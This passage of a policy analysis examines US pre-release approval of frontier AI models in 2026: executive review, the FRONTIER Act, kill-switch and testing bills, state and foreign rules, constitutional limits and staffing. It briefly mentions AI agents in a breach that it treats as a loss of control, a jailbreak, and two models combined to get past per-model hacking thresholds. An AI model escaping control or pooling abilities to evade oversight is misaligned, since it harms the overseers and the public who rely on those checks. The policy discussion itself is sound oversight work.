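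Officials could let each threshold lapse after six months unless they renew or change it in writing. The objection is that anyone who published a dangerous open model could then loosen the rules for everyone else. Officials can limit that problem by lifting only the waiting period, and they could also require evidence that defenders had used the time to repair their systems.

### Abilities that combine

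Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then building an exploit for it. One model finds the flaw 60% of the time but builds the exploit only 10% of the time, so it completes 6% of attacks. A second model has the opposite strengths and also completes 6%. If somebody uses the first model to find flaws and the second to build exploits, and their successes are independent, the pair completes 36% of attacks. A reviewer who tested each model separately against a 20% threshold would clear both, even though together they exceed it.

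Neither model in July's Hugging Face breach had a Critical rating, but hundreds of agents running on them could share what they found. De Mooy calls it a structural blind spot that current laws and policies attach duties to single models, while risk increasingly comes from systems of models, tools and data. She would also make the people who assemble such a system responsible for it.

Testers can't try every combination, but they could test a new model alongside the best available tools and open-weight models, and as a large group of agents working together. A model that looks harmless alone might then be placed in a higher tier. This could happen to the mathematics model above if it turned out to be good at planning attacks that another model could carry out. Developers would object that this makes them responsible for other people's products, but attackers will combine those products with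 the model anyway.

### A shorter wait for science

Regulators could review models with scientific benefits first without changing what their developers have to prove, as they do in priority review for drugs. Suppose a 30-day review consists of 10 days waiting for testers, 12 days of testing and 8 days of discussion. Removing the wait and discussing results as they arrive might shorten it to 14 days with the same tests. This would work for Astra as well as for a model that can't hack.

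To qualify for priority review, the developer should have to show what the model adds for scientists outside the company. Officials could give a few researchers access at the start of the review and look at their results before deciding on priority.

Regulators would also have to limit how many models get priority review, since nearly every AI company can claim that its next model will help science. Giving every model priority would leave the wait as long as before.

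## Who should have the power to approve, and under what law?

Any system of tiers leaves officials with hard decisions, such as whether a fault in OpenAI's test systems was serious enough to delay GPT-5.6. In 2026 a few executive branch officials made such decisions under unpublished rules, and developers had no clear way to appeal. This troubles supporters of both faster and slower approval.

### Licensing in all but name?

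The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though none did so alone. These steps ranged from the June export controls on Anthropic's models to the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. The think tank says OpenAI's consent was voluntary "in name only" because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. It complained mainly that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Officials finished a framework in August, so the companies they briefed presumably now know the requirements, but no one else does.

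The White House answers critics by citing the text of the order, which rules out a licensing requirement. This is legally correct, since a developer could decline the review and release its model without violating the order. The critics are concerned about what would happen to that developer afterward. A company could settle the dispute by declining the review and launching its model, but none is known to have tried. The Commerce Department has used export controls against a model only once, after the model's launch and in response to a specific report of a jailbreak. One case is weak evidence of a general threat, but a company with billions of dollars at stake may not want to take the risk.

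Whether approval is called a licence matters because a licence normally comes with protections, such as a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Under the present arrangement, a developer may have to wait as if it needed a licence, without getting any of these protections.

### Favouritism and the advantage of size

The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank often opposes this administration, but nothing in the public parts of the framework would prevent either.

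The government's treatment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a real case. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. Four months later another department took Anthropic's models off the market. Allies of the administration denied that the feud played a part.

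Anthropic lost its main product under a legal order, while OpenAI only had to limit a launch after officials asked it to. Hostility to Anthropic would explain the difference, but so would the timing, since officials reached OpenAI before its launch and had learned something from the earlier episode. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Without written reasons, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and officials who acted in good faith can't prove that they did.

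People with no formal role in the decision can also influence it. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, was instrumental in getting President Trump to postpone the order in May. He dropped his opposition once officials shortened the review period. Some developers have also made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions.

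Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework. Some smaller and open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others think the exemption for open models helps companies catch up by giving them fewer obstacles. Both could be true, because an exempt company can launch sooner, but a bank choosing a supplier may want the approval that the company was never able to seek. A published way to volunteer for review would remove much of this disadvantage.

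### Secret rules and dependent testers

*August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August to ask how the process worked. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents.

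This secrecy makes it impossible for outsiders to judge the framework, because they don't know whose access it restricts. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", reportedly. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff couldn't freely use their model while officials examined it. If so, the review restricts internal use, where most of the incidents in 2026 happened, and is a much more serious safety measure than it appears. If the rule covers government employees instead, it is an ordinary security measure.

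Secrecy makes the testers' independence more important because nobody else can check their work. The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, is now called CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently had the unit's officials answer informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). This arrangement may simply coordinate agencies that had worked against each other in June, but it could also put pressure on testers to clear a favoured company's model or find fault with another's.

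Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsors the main House bill, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question the agency's work. Moving oversight from the intelligence agencies to a civilian agency would help only if that agency published its decisions and could resist the White House.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Part of the secrecy is easy to defend, though hardly anyone has done so in public. Secret tests are harder to train for, and they don't show attackers which weaknesses nobody has checked. A review might also turn up unpatched flaws in widely used software, or expose a developer's trade secrets.

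These are good reasons to hide test questions and some results, but not to hide the definition of a covered model, the possible outcomes or the number of completed reviews.

The argument that the executive branch can act faster is stronger. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch, and officials built the framework in about 60 days. Congress would have to pass a law, and an agency would then have to write the detailed rules. Trahan's bill allows 180 days for the most important of these rules, which is longer than the 131 days OpenAI took to go from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

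Many critics accept that the executive must sometimes act first. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who wants compulsory testing, told Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026) that he was glad the administration was doing some of this informally, but wanted "a little more process around it". The dispute is therefore mostly about whether officials who step in must then give reasons, set an end date and answer to a court.

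### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. It would not require government approval before an ordinary release. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three groups of developers, with duties that add up:

| Developer | Who falls in the group | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
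| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Keep a licensed outside verifier with access to its records at any time |

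The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines them as good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Executive Order 14409 contains no such comparison. Under the bill, scientific discoveries would count in a model's favour, but the verifier would have no better figures for their value than anyone else.

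The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill includes rules on funding and independence to address this. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved was later found to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, or at least to report many possible problems.

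The government's strongest power would be the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding.

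If the bill had been law on 12 June, when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, the Secretary could have suspended the model that day, provided the danger seemed too urgent for a warning. But the order would have had to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy. Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing, with the burden of proof on the Secretary, and then gone to a federal court in Washington. The provisional order would have expired on 27 July. Fable might not have returned any sooner than it did, but Anthropic and Congress would have known what the company had to fix.

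Anthropic would probably have argued that weaker models already on sale could do the same things, but it is unclear whether this would have worked. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its exemption for public information covers only information available from a source other than this kind of AI model.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would weaken the threat of restriction behind today's voluntary review but not remove it, because a department could still give another reason, such as foreign access, which the Commerce Department controlled in June.

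The bill has two serious gaps. Its computing threshold would exclude most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, and officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. The emergency power also applies only when the threatened harm is very large. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control, but the Secretary might have struggled to show that it threatened 50 people or $1 billion of property.

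### Other ways to stop a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill suits a model already causing trouble but would do little to help officials judge beforehand whether a model is safe to release.

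In the Senate, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal propose in S. 2938 that the Energy Department test advanced models. Developers could not deploy a model, even a harmless one, unless they took part in the programme and supplied what the department asked for. The bill comes closer to a licence than the other proposals, but a developer that cooperated could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests.

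Anthropic circulated its own draft in October. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and could do so only for a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm similar in scale to the harm covered by the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make it harder to block dangerous models than under current law. Anthropic replied that it would reconsider the risk thresholds.

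| | Who could stop a model | On what ground | How quickly, and for how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2026 | Commerce Department by export control; White House by request | National security, with no published test | Within days; no fixed end | Very limited |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once if necessary; 45 or 90 days, with renewal | Hearing, then federal court |
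| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Risk of catastrophic harm | In steps, from slowing to shutdown | None in the sponsors' summary |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Developer has not complied with the testing programme | Release waits until it complies | Ordinary courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | As soon as the court rules | Higher court |

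Going to court first need not be slow, because a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours. The proof that Anthropic's draft requires is the harder part, because in the first days after a jailbreak or a breach, officials may know that a model is dangerous but be unable to show that 50 people are at risk.

The FRONTIER Act best balances these for ordinary releases. It would remove the wait, require more evidence from the biggest developers and let them appeal if the government stepped in. But the government might learn of a dangerous ability only after the public had the model. Adding a short test by officials, with a published deadline, would address that without creating a general licence.

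### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills but the full House had not voted on any of them. The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal at the start of November.

The Senate did no better. Negotiators had worked on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI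 safety bill after Republican objection*).

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their seats at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. To override a veto by Trump, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even with every Democrat in favour. He opposed new restrictions in September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

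Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their authority. A law in early 2027 is possible but would need unusual agreement.

Republican leaders prefer self-regulation instead. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to, but doing so together could expose them to antitrust suits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after leading companies backed a slower pace, four paying subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing them of breaking antitrust law by coordinating. A law that set each company's obligations would protect them better than an agreement among competitors.

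### States and other countries

American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and developers must report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, and 72 hours in New York. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Neither state requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

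California enacted laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors, which could provide some of the outside checkers that the federal bills depend on. Florida has instead asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeds, a judge in one state could decide the pace for the whole country.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A single national rule would spare developers from having to meet several reporting deadlines. But if the federal agency were weak or under political pressure, states could no longer respond with their own rules of this kind. The June draft of the bill would have overridden state law for only three years. The July version would override fewer kinds of state law, but the sponsors' summary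 gives no end date.

The European Union also lets developers launch a model without prior approval. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and restrict or recall a model. European law places many more duties on developers than American law does, but American officials have in practice been readier to delay a release.

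China comes closest to a formal licence. A company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. These checks focus on the service's output, including on politics, so they are a poor model for reviewing hacking ability. They also apply to services offered to the public in China, and do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights worldwide. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that in September China issued a new version of its AI safety governance framework, and 20 governments and the EU adopted a call for control of frontier models.

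Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to block a model and relies on developers' cooperation. Yet the public has learned more about the Astra models' hacking ability from the institute's published tests than from anything the American government has released. A tester without the power to approve may find it easier to be open, because a company can sell its product whatever the tester finds.

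That arrangement depends partly on the American government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, so there was no complete ban in that case. But if American officials insisted on seeing each model first, British testers could have less time than they need, or the developer would have to delay the launch.

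### Constitutional limits

Congress has broad power to regulate products sold across state lines, but a president acting alone has less. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who ordered developers to obtain licences would face a similar objection, which may partly explain why the administration insists that its review is voluntary.

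Export controls rest on a law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but that law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency. The government can therefore use export controls quickly, and a company has little to argue in court except that the government has violated the Constitution.

Free speech could become the most important constitutional argument against requiring approval. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and struck down the government's rules requiring a licence to publish it. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the ruling never became a firm precedent. Courts have yet to settle whether model weights are speech. Weights are mostly numbers that no person can read, but publishing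 them communicates something to other researchers. A developer of open-weight models would therefore have a better case than a company contesting officials' shutdown of its hosted hacking tool.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a government that licenses speech must decide quickly, allow prompt court review and bear the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A tiered system that required developers of open-weight models to prove safety before publishing would face much greater legal risk, even though that burden may be sensible for safety.

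The Constitution also limits how far Congress can supervise the executive. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might override a decision to restrict a model. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), such an override must pass both chambers and go to the president, who could veto it. A regulator's independence is also harder to protect since the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. A president could probably dismiss the head of a new AI regulator at will, so preventing favouritism would depend mostly on public reasons and appeals to the courts.

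### Are there enough reviewers?

Even fair rules won't produce quick and careful decisions without people to carry them out. The Brennan Center reported in June that CISA, one of the three bodies in charge of the review, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by another $700 million. The National Security Agency had avoided steep cuts but lost leaders in a purge the year before. The Treasury knows the threats to banks but, in the Brennan Center's view, lacks the expertise to lead a review of AI.

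Staffing could greatly affect how long approval takes. Between 3 September and 17 November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released five leading models, or about one every 19 days. Suppose one team reviewed every model in turn and needed 30 days for each. At that pace, about 19 models would arrive in a year and the team would finish 12, leaving a backlog of seven models, or about seven months of work. The next developer would face a long wait regardless of the official time limit. If the team had to keep up with releases, it could spend only 19 days on each model. A second team would remove the backlog and allow the full 30 days for every model.

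The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work to private verifiers, who can pay higher salaries than the government. Officials would still need enough expertise to license those verifiers and notice when one missed something, as the Federal Aviation Administration failed to do with Boeing. The sponsors' summary mentions no new money for this. Unless Congress provides some, officials will have to approve models either late or without proper review.
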